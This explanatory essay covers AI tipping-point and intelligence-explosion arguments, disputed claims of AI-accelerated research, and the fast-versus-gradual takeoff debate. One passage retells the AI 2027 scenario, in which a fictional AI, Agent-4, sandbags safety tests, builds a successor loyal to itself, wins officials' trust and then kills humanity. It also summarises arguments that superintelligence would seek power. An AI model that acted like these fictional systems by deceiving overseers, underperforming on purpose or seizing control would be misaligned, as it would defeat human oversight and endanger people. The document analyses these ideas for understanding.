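# AI tipping-point scenarios: the single-breakthrough argument, the missing blueprint for AGI, and whether the threshold has been crossed

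## What a tipping-point scenario claims

A tipping-point scenario is a forecast in which artificial intelligence (AI) crosses one threshold, which sets off rapid, self-reinforcing change. In the usual version, researchers make a breakthrough, the resulting machines help to build better machines, and within a few years the world looks very different. Some people present this as good news, others as a warning. For decades the idea interested mainly mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers, but by late 2026 it had appeared in stock-market filings and general magazines. That November, Mother Jones quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario AI 2027, who now expected the decisive runaway "in 2027 after all" (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The magazine added that many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested.

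### The argument in five steps

Written out as an argument, the story has five steps.

1. A breakthrough separates today's AI systems from the decisive ones.
2. Somebody will make that breakthrough.
3. The resulting AI improves its successors, ever faster.
4. Nothing stops this soon.
5. Society changes quickly as a result.

Each of the five steps could fail separately. Progress may come from many small improvements rather than a single missing breakthrough. If a breakthrough is missing, researchers may never find it. An AI as good as its makers might keep improving its successors but never get faster at it, because each improvement is harder than the last. A law or a shortage of chips, electricity or money could get in the way. And a laboratory might have a very powerful system while hospitals, courts and building sites change little. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the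 earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about a one in three chance.

The scenario depends more on step 3 than on step 1, though. If step 1 is false because ordinary progress is enough, AI could still gradually enter the loop in step 3, without a breakthrough that anyone could date. Without that loop, AI would be an important new technology, but there would be no tipping point. So an objection to the idea of a single breakthrough is not by itself an objection to fast change.

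### Where the argument comes from

The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this remark near the start of its timeline of such ideas. The word "singularity" entered the discussion indirectly. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. His second-hand, one-sentence account does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men described it that way.

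The mechanism comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, a former colleague of Turing's. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which describes present systems fairly well.

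The word "unquestionably" in that passage depends on further assumptions. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement could be small or slow to arrive, and the gains could shrink from one round to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers later formalized the argument, which makes these assumptions easier to see.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) turned the mechanism into a dated forecast. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a symposium sponsored by NASA that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left. AI was one of four routes he described. Large computer networks might also "wake up", links between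 people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

Vinge used an analogy to argue that progress would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials even faster would outpace us by a similar margin, and they would also create more intelligent minds. On step 4, Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first.

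He also described how the scenario might fail to happen. If brains compute far more than most researchers then believed, hardware could fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and its progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. People would have very powerful machines, but no runaway improvement.

### Terms that come apart

In this argument, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, describes AGI as systems that outperform humans on most tasks, which is stricter about performance but looser about the range of tasks. Because definitions vary, any claim that AGI has arrived needs to state the one it uses, ideally one that systems can be scored against. Superintelligence is AI far better than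 the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, roughly what Good called an ultraintelligent machine.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. The term doesn't imply that the rounds get faster. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses it more narrowly in *When AI builds itself*, reserving it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. An intelligence explosion is the special case of recursive self-improvement in which capability rises faster and faster. Journalists often treat the two as the same. For example, Marketplace, in *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), explains recursive self-improvement as AI building itself and thereby "leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities". That definition already assumes step 3. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits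 of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" is, which is a fair question as long as people choose the research problems and buy the chips.

Two invented cases show that AGI and an intelligence explosion can occur separately. Suppose a company builds an AI that does any desk job as well as a competent person, and sets ten thousand copies to work on AI research. Experiments still need scarce chips, and each improvement takes twice the work of the one before while making the copies only slightly more productive, so the company has AGI but there is no explosion. Now suppose a system can do little except write code, design training experiments and read the results. If each version produces a better one in less time, there is an explosion even though the system is not fully general. It might become general later, but the explosion alone does not establish that it will.

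In mathematics, "singularity" can mean a point in time at which a quantity becomes infinite. For example, 1/(10 − t) equals 1 when t is 9, 10 when t is 9.9 and 100 when t is 9.99, and it is undefined when t is 10. In futurism, the word means a point after which prediction or control fails. Vinge used it in this sense, for a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His singularity does not require any quantity to become infinite. He called the change an "exponential runaway", and exponential growth, however steep, is finite at every date.

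### Tipping, as opposed to growing fast

A tipping point is the point at which a process starts to keep itself going, and conditions before and after it differ in kind. For example, a chair leaned back on its hind legs drops forward again when the sitter stops pushing, but past a certain angle it falls backward without any further push.

Growth can be very fast without a tipping point. Savings at 7% interest double about every ten years, though the growth rate never changes. Where the curve seems to "take off" depends mostly on the scale of the graph. If AI improves quickly because companies spend more each year on chips and staff, its progress resembles the growth of those savings, and it would slow when spending slowed. The tipping-point claim is that beyond some level of capability, AI's own contribution to its development keeps raising the pace without a matching increase in money and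 work from people.

People often confuse rapid progress with a tipping point. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as reported by Shivam in *AI singularity explained*. But Altman also placed the moment on one continuous exponential, with no single decisive tipping point, so he was describing very fast growth. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected, in a comment Shivam quotes, that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

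### How present systems are made

The leading systems of 2026 are built around large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives passages from an enormous collection of text and assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. A training program compares this prediction with the actual text and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of adjustments, the network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning that no programmer wrote down. Scaling means enlarging the network, the data and the amount of computation together. Prediction error then tends to fall along a smooth curve, so developers can forecast a bigger model's error, but they cannot reliably forecast what it will be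 able to do. Better methods also help, by achieving the same result with less computation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall capability as the product of training computation and gains from better methods. AI can most directly help to improve AI by contributing to the research that finds these methods.

A pretrained network only continues text. To make it good at tasks, developers use reinforcement learning: the model produces many attempts, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best where success is easy to check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct, which is one reason these systems are strong at code and mathematics. Developers then turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software that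 carries out its commands. The model writes an instruction to search the web or run a program, the software executes it and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Anthropic describes this progression in its own offices, from chatbots that supplied short snippets of code in 2023 to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents in 2026. Because much AI research consists of writing and running code, these agents mean that step 3 is no longer purely speculative.

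### Four thresholds

People who announce that AI has crossed "the threshold" and people who deny it often have different thresholds in mind. At least four are in play:

- (a) AGI, on a stated definition;
- (b) AI doubling the pace of AI progress;
- (c) AI research done without people;
- (d) acceleration that sustains itself.

One can occur without another. A system that is excellent at code and poor at nearly everything else could bring about (b) without (a), and AI research could run without people at a constant pace, which would be (c) without (d).

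Disputes over (a) are largely about what "general" covers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived, according to Shivam. On 22 November Elon Musk went further, declaring that superintelligence was here, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista reported the exchange in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) and noted that Musk neither identified the model nor offered specific evidence. AI can succeed at mathematics while failing at driving. That combination counts against AGI if the definition includes physical skill, but leaves the question open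 if the definition is purely cognitive.

Threshold (b) has the most precise wording, because Anthropic wrote a version of it into its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes two requirements. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in computation. Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra thinks it already has, but she relies on an investigation that she did not take part in and whose unredacted results she did not see.

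That investigation found that scores on Anthropic's internal index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the rate may have less or more than doubled. The finding also covers only one company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Outsiders can see that something sped up, but they cannot properly check how much of the speedup AI caused.

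There is less disagreement on (c). Anthropic wrote in June 2026, "We are not there yet". Five months later, its co-founder Sam McCandlish relayed METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces his statement. But The Indian Express reports that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

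The tipping-point scenario depends on threshold (d), but people easily mistake (b) for it. Research can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. Cotra points out that faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. She still thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The technology writer Ramez Naam expects diminishing returns to outweigh any compounding. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his argument that each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up, and that further progress should require exponentially more computing power and money. Both positions are projections, because a single year of faster progress at one company is about equally consistent with lasting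 runaway acceleration and a one-time speed-up.

In December 2026 researchers, company heads and critics still disagreed about which of the four thresholds, if any, AI had crossed.

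## The hopeful and the fearful version of the same story

People who look forward to an AI tipping point and people who think it could kill everyone agree on nearly all of the five steps but disagree about what follows them. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) wrote that optimists and pessimists often both appeal to the singularity, and that both expect it to change the economy and society fundamentally. Walsh belonged to neither group, because he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought a runaway unlikely.

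### What the two versions have in common

Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* states the hopeful version briefly and clearly. Altman (2025) considers steps 1 and 2 largely complete, because the hard-won insights behind OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 "will take us very far". He says step 3 has begun in a "larval" form, with people using AI to speed up AI research. He adds two further loops, in which income from AI pays for more data centres and robots may one day build more robots and chip factories. He expects technological progress to keep accelerating (step 4), and whole classes of jobs to disappear while the world grows rich so quickly that new social policies become affordable (step 5). He calls the change "gentle" because he expects people to adapt and each new wonder to become routine soon.

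Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, focused on step 5 in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to the excerpts in Axios' *Shield your eyes*, he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. If progress elsewhere kept pace, people would defeat most diseases and billions would escape poverty.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces a grander version of the story through the books of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argues that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but a steeper successor takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse in the mid-2040s, and intelligence eventually to spread through the universe. His account fits step 1 least well, since no single technology in it is decisive.

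On the fearful side, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002, in a passage that Walsh quotes, that the period in which humans and machines are roughly matched "will likely be brief". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about how a superintelligent AI might emerge, behave and threaten humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state their thesis in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI makes a similar case in *The Problem*, which Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse in *The Stories We Govern By*. MIRI argues that a superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would seek more resources and control, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. The AI would have little reason to spare people, because keeping them around is "unlikely to be the most efficient solution" to any problem it has.

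Both sides expect step 4 to hold by default, though they want opposite things. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". MIRI wants governments to build an international "off switch" and fears that they won't. Fisher and Severini call both camps "transformationalists" and contrast them with sceptics, some of whom regard AI as a normal technology.

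### One scenario with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells one story that branches near the end, which makes it easier to see what separates the hopeful outcome from the fearful one.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. The company runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. Experiments still need scarce computing power, so the copies speed up the search for better methods only about fiftyfold, which is still roughly a year's progress every week. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

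Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part was meant to instil honesty, but outside a few areas where the facts could be checked, a convincing falsehood scored as well as the truth. The safety team finds only indirect signs of the misalignment. For example, Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been holding back. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, officials join company leaders on an oversight committee, and in October 2027 the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

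In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gains officials' trust by giving excellent advice. In 2029 Agent-5 reaches a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and a jointly designed AI replaces both. By then most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. In mid-2030 the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons to take the remaining land.

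In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the memory shared by copies of Agent-4, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions the copies in isolation. Their stories contradict each other, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement that reasons in plain English. The replacement is misaligned too, but people can read its reasoning and would notice any plotting. By January 2028, OpenBrain has used it to develop a version with the intended goals. Meanwhile, the President has most of the American rivals' computing power sold to OpenBrain, which helps it regain its lead. Axios summarises the result as an abundant future, reached "with a few bumps".

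| Premise | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Can people make the AI's goals match theirs? | No; quick fixes hide the mismatch | Yes, after about three months' work on a model they can read |
| Who controls the AI? | Nobody, in practice; officials keep their posts and follow its advice | A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials |
| How do people share the gains? | A luxurious universal income, until 2030 | Both main US parties promise an income to anyone who loses a job |
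| Is there time to correct mistakes? | No; the last plausible chance passes in December 2027 | Just enough, though checking costs the company its lead |

Steps 1 to 5 happen in both endings. Even after the vote to slow down, superintelligence arrives within six months, in April 2028, and factories on both sides of the Pacific start producing robots. The endings diverge at the vote, which would have gone the other way if two members had changed their minds. But the vote alone doesn't settle the outcome, because Agent-4 is misaligned either way. Continuing would have been far less dangerous if its goals had been sound, and a short slowdown would have achieved little if the repair had taken three years rather than three months. The good ending therefore depends on the engineering assumption that people can discover and repair a misaligned AI within months, before a rival overtakes them.

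*AI 2027* does not treat its two endings as equally likely. Its authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They endorse the choice to slow down, but not the rest of that ending as a plan. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Detail makes a forecast less likely to come true, but it gives people something specific to examine. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an admiring reply, is gloomier. It describes the race ending as the only realistic path and the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

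For most of 2028 and 2029, people in the race ending live in something like the world that Altman and Amodei hope for, so a run of cures and rising incomes would not show that the hopeful version was right. This also makes the fearful version hard to refute, since its supporters can interpret years of good behaviour by an AI as patience. In the story, people who keep warning about AI are mocked for this reason. A fair test needs evidence about the AI's goals that does not depend on its behaviour when it has reason to behave well.

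### The premises that divide the camps

Alignment means making an AI's goals match human intentions. Altman lists it as the first thing to do, and he admits that engineers already get it wrong in a small way with social media feeds, which serve users' short-term impulses at the expense of what they want in the long run. His essay contains no method for achieving it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked him for publishing the essay but objected that it tries to reassure readers when the default outcome is "not fine". Both men think alignment is necessary, but they disagree about what happens if people carry on as they are.

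An aligned AI still has to follow somebody's instructions. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world, perhaps by training the AI to be secretly loyal to them. They hold back partly because the AI's readable reasoning would expose the plan. Success at alignment could make this problem worse, because an AI that reliably follows instructions would be more useful in a coup. Altman proposes keeping superintelligence from being "too concentrated with any person, company, or country", but someone would have to enforce that against the companies and governments with the most computing power.

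The disagreement about sharing the gains is a more familiar political one. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, while Andreessen trusts markets to spread the benefits. For people who expect extinction, distribution matters much less. Whether the gains are shared barely affects the plot of *AI 2027*, in which both endings include generous payments. But it could determine whether most people would call a future hopeful. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly and left everyone else poor would satisfy the first premise and still be bad for most of the world.

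Time to correct mistakes probably matters most, because it affects the other three. Altman expects that "some things will go really wrong" and that society will learn and adapt. People have usually dealt with new technology this way, and it works if the mistakes are visible and survivable. In the race ending, the mistake is neither, because the AI hides it until nobody can reverse it. Over decades, engineers could repair many alignment failures and legislatures could deal with control and distribution, but if they had only a year, both would need to be right almost at once.

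This is also the premise that policy can most directly change. In July 2026, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was promoting a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the plan relies on a slowdown that the United States and China can each verify. It would give people more time between steps without stopping development.

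### Whether the labels fit

"Technophobic" is a poor label for the fearful camp, though writers often use it alongside "techno-utopian" for the hopeful one. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 over fears about AI, did some of the research that made today's systems possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, used to work at OpenAI. Bostrom is concerned partly because he has a very high estimate of what humanity could still achieve with technology. As Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) explain in *AI going rogue?*, his idea of an existential risk rests on the loss of humanity's future potential, including the value of all later generations.

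Several authors hold both versions. Amodei wrote that most people underestimate "how radical the upside of AI could be" and also how bad the risks could be, and his company builds the systems he worries about. Two years before *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The two versions are consistent, since it is reasonable to think that a technology powerful enough to end most diseases could also do enormous harm. It is harder to reconcile believing in extinction risk with building the technology quickly, and that decision needs its own defence, for instance that somebody less careful would otherwise build it first.

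"Techno-utopian" is better. It suits Kurzweil, who calls the singularity humanity's "destiny", and Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem. It suits Altman less well, because he expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and he names alignment and concentrated power as dangers. "Hopeful" and "fearful" are safer because they describe what a person expects to happen, whatever they think of technology in general.

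Hinton has suggested that disposition explains why people who accept the same steps expect such different endings. Fisher and Severini cite his remark that his own worry about extinction comes from being "mildly depressed". He is probably at least partly right, because the evidence on the premises is thin enough for temperament to influence people's conclusions. Others point to money. Andreessen accuses some of the executives who warn of catastrophe of wanting regulation that keeps out competitors, while Axios remarks that an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars may have to promise paradise. These explanations may be true of particular people, but a gloomy or self-interested person can still be right. Researchers can also test part of the dispute directly, with results that don't depend on anyone's mood. For example, they can deliberately train a model to have a hidden goal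 and check whether their tools detect it.

### Two studies of the stories themselves

Some scholars study the scenarios as texts and ask what their authors take for granted. Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of academic literature in September 2024 for papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233 entries and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. At least two of the three authors read each one, looking at how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and which material and social conditions it mentioned.

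The reviewers found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers linked loss of control to AI becoming conscious or self-aware, usually without explaining how that would happen. Numerical forecasts were common. One paper put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, institutions and politics that any such future depends on. The reviewers concluded that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", or problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritise.

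Defenders of the scenarios could reply that the search excluded the main texts of this debate, which are books, blogs and reports, so weak journal papers are little evidence of whether the case in *Superintelligence* is sound. *AI 2027* does include material conditions, such as each country's share of the world's computing power, the electricity use of a Chinese data centre, and the role of export controls and Taiwanese chip factories. These figures are assumptions in a story, but readers can check them. Defenders could also drop consciousness from the argument, since the danger of Agent-4 comes from what its training rewarded, whether or not it feels anything. And an explicit 5% is easier to criticise than "it might happen", although the reviewers are right that a number can make a guess seem more authoritative than it is.

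The review acknowledges that it did not cover the whole field and that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere. It also reports most of its findings as "many" or "few" papers rather than as counts, which makes it hard to judge how typical the worst examples are. Defenders most need to answer the complaint about missing material conditions, because steps 3 and 4 depend on those conditions.

Oldenburg and Papyshev used a much smaller sample of three manifesto-like texts, each representing a different "imaginary", or shared vision of how technology will shape society. MIRI's *The Problem* represented the fear of extinction, and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represented the wish to accelerate. The third text came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers concentrate on present harms such as surveillance and exploited labour. The study compared each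 text's vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science, and how much it leaves to human choice.

MIRI puts survival first, Andreessen growth, and DAIR justice for marginalised communities, including the right to refuse a technology. DAIR comes closest to rejecting some kinds of AI outright but does not accept the tipping-point scenario, which is another reason not to call the scenario's fearful half "technophobic". Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts present the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes, whether global control, free markets or grassroots organisation. They call this "critical juncture" logic and argue that it crowds out more flexible policies. They also see similar assumptions in the laws and AI strategies of several governments, but they did not investigate how the ideas got there.

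MIRI's supporters could fairly object to the word "deterministic". An engineer who warns that a dam will burst unless someone repairs it is making a conditional claim, and assumes that someone can repair it. The choice of texts also affects the result, because people write manifestos to urge action, so three manifestos were always likely to describe the present as decisive. Still, the pattern appears in *AI 2027*, where humanity's fate depends on one committee's vote in one month. A real transition might offer many smaller chances to notice and correct errors, especially if AI improves through a long series of modest advances.

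## One breakthrough or many small steps

Step 1 is the claim that a breakthrough separates today's AI systems from the decisive ones. Much of the disagreement about it arises because people use "breakthrough" for three things that can each occur without the others: a new idea, a jump in measured performance, and a lasting change in the rate of progress.

### What each looks like on a graph

Suppose the best score on an AI test rises by 10 points a year, from 100 at the start to 130 in year 3. Researchers then publish a new idea. The table shows three ways the scores could continue.

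| Year | New idea, no visible effect | One-off jump | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 4 | 140 | 170 | 150 |
| 5 | 150 | 180 | 170 |
| 6 | 160 | 190 | 190 |
| 10 | 200 | 230 | 270 |

If the idea has no visible effect, the graph stays a straight line and doesn't show when the idea arrived. The idea may have been useless, or it may be one of the many that keep the line rising. If the idea causes a one-off jump, the score in year 4 is 170, which the old trend would have reached in year 7, and the line then climbs at its old slope. If the idea makes progress faster, the line has no jump but rises twice as steeply from year 3 on.

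In year 6, the jump and the faster rate both give a score of 190. Someone who saw only that score would know that progress had beaten the old trend, but not whether it would keep doing so.

A lasting change in the rate of progress matters most for the tipping-point scenario, because a jump brings progress forward only once. Even a faster rate isn't an intelligence explosion, since scores in the last column still rise by the same 20 points every year.

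### The debate over a single key insight

The best-known argument about step 1 began in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a later in-person debate. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local rise in one AI's ability. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

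Yudkowsky bases his case on insight, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Programmers with an insight into intelligence could gain a sudden advantage over everyone who lacked it, and an AI that learned to do AI theory could improve abruptly. His main evidence is biological. Chimpanzees have mostly the same brain areas as people, so he argues that the remaining differences in design must matter a great deal. He compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't reach someone who is 90% the right person.

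Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help them build better tools. In 1968 they showed an audience the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. Engelbart understood decades early which tools would matter, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He thinks the same is true of minds, whose ability comes mostly from content (the many things they know) and little from architecture (their basic design). Similarly, few people would leave New York, despite its many badly designed parts, for an empty city with a better street plan.

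Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was weak because the mouse did not make its inventor smarter. He also argued that content would not be an obstacle if there were a master trick for acquiring it faster, as the scientific method was for people. Hanson did not deny that such insights exist, but he thinks their sizes roughly follow a power law, with a few that apply widely and many that apply narrowly. He thinks most of the value of innovation comes from the small ones. He also expects groups that share improvements to outpace a project that works alone.

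Both men could cite Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own rules, including its rules for rewriting rules. It won a war-game championship and then stopped finding improvements. Yudkowsky thought it had lacked insight, while its creator, Douglas Lenat, decided it had lacked knowledge and started Cyc, a project to enter knowledge by hand. Cyc never became a powerful general AI either, which Yudkowsky counted as mild evidence for his side.

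Stronger evidence arrived in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that discarding centuries of human knowledge had made the program play better. Its design was also simpler than that of earlier versions. Hanson, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, answered that one big earthquake should barely change anyone's estimate of how common big earthquakes are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed testing whether AI research advances in unusually large lumps by checking whether a few papers collect a larger share of citations in AI than in other fields. He expected no such difference. He later conceded that citations might track a paper's rank within its field, and so look the same however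 large the top advances were.

Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. Kokotajlo, in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, observed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 beat many specialised programs by using a simple, standard design with a great deal of computation. That favours Yudkowsky on architecture. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense, and they improved over several years and at several rival companies. Hanson's view has fared better so far on whether one project would leave the rest of the world behind.

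The history each man relied on mattered at least as much to their disagreement as the technology did. Hanson generalised from industrial innovation and Yudkowsky from the evolution of the human brain. Their dispute is a good example of Fisher and Severini's claim that disputes about AI's future are disagreements over the history of technological change. Hanson does expect rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects it to be spread across the world instead of concentrated in one system.

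### Whether a worse version comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave a more general reason to expect gradual progress. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build that first. An AI slightly worse than the decisive one would already transform the economy. The decisive system would therefore arrive in a world that AI was already changing very quickly.

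Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned this into a forecast about economic growth, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Annual growth would rise from about 3% to about 19%, and later to 100%. People call this view "slow takeoff", although even 19% a year is far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

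In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that a breakthrough almost always has some precursor, but denied that the precursor must have nearly the same effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile of uranium and graphite was almost able to do so, yet it produced almost no useful power. Similarly, chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but can't build spacecraft. Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build spacecraft, while companies work directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of abilities. He added that regulation and slow adoption could keep useful but not decisive AI from affecting growth figures much,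 so the economy might look ordinary until the decisive system arrived.

Christiano's argument works best where many firms compete and customers will pay for an imperfect product. It fits AI companies well, since they sell a new version every few months. It is weaker for abilities that are worth little until they are nearly complete, or for systems that a company uses only internally. His growth forecast cannot settle the matter yet. Output has not doubled in four years, but both men would have expected that at this stage, and on Yudkowsky's view such a doubling might never happen.

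### How often older technologies jumped

Both sides argued from examples, so a research group called AI Impacts tried counting them. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group recorded every discontinuity of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a discontinuity "robust" if it judged, subjectively, that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

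AI Impacts (2019) looked for likely cases of sudden progress rather than picking technologies at random. The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered bounties, then looked for measures with enough historical data. They warned that this probably skewed the sample heavily towards large discontinuities, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how often sudden progress occurs.

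AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, in 20 of the trends. Only ten events caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust, and 12 of the trends (32%) contained at least one. On average, such discontinuities accounted for about 14% of the total progress in a trend. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the rate about 8%.

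Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the other nine events, which include an Egyptian pyramid, two telegraph cables, a German gun that shelled Paris, and a superconductor.

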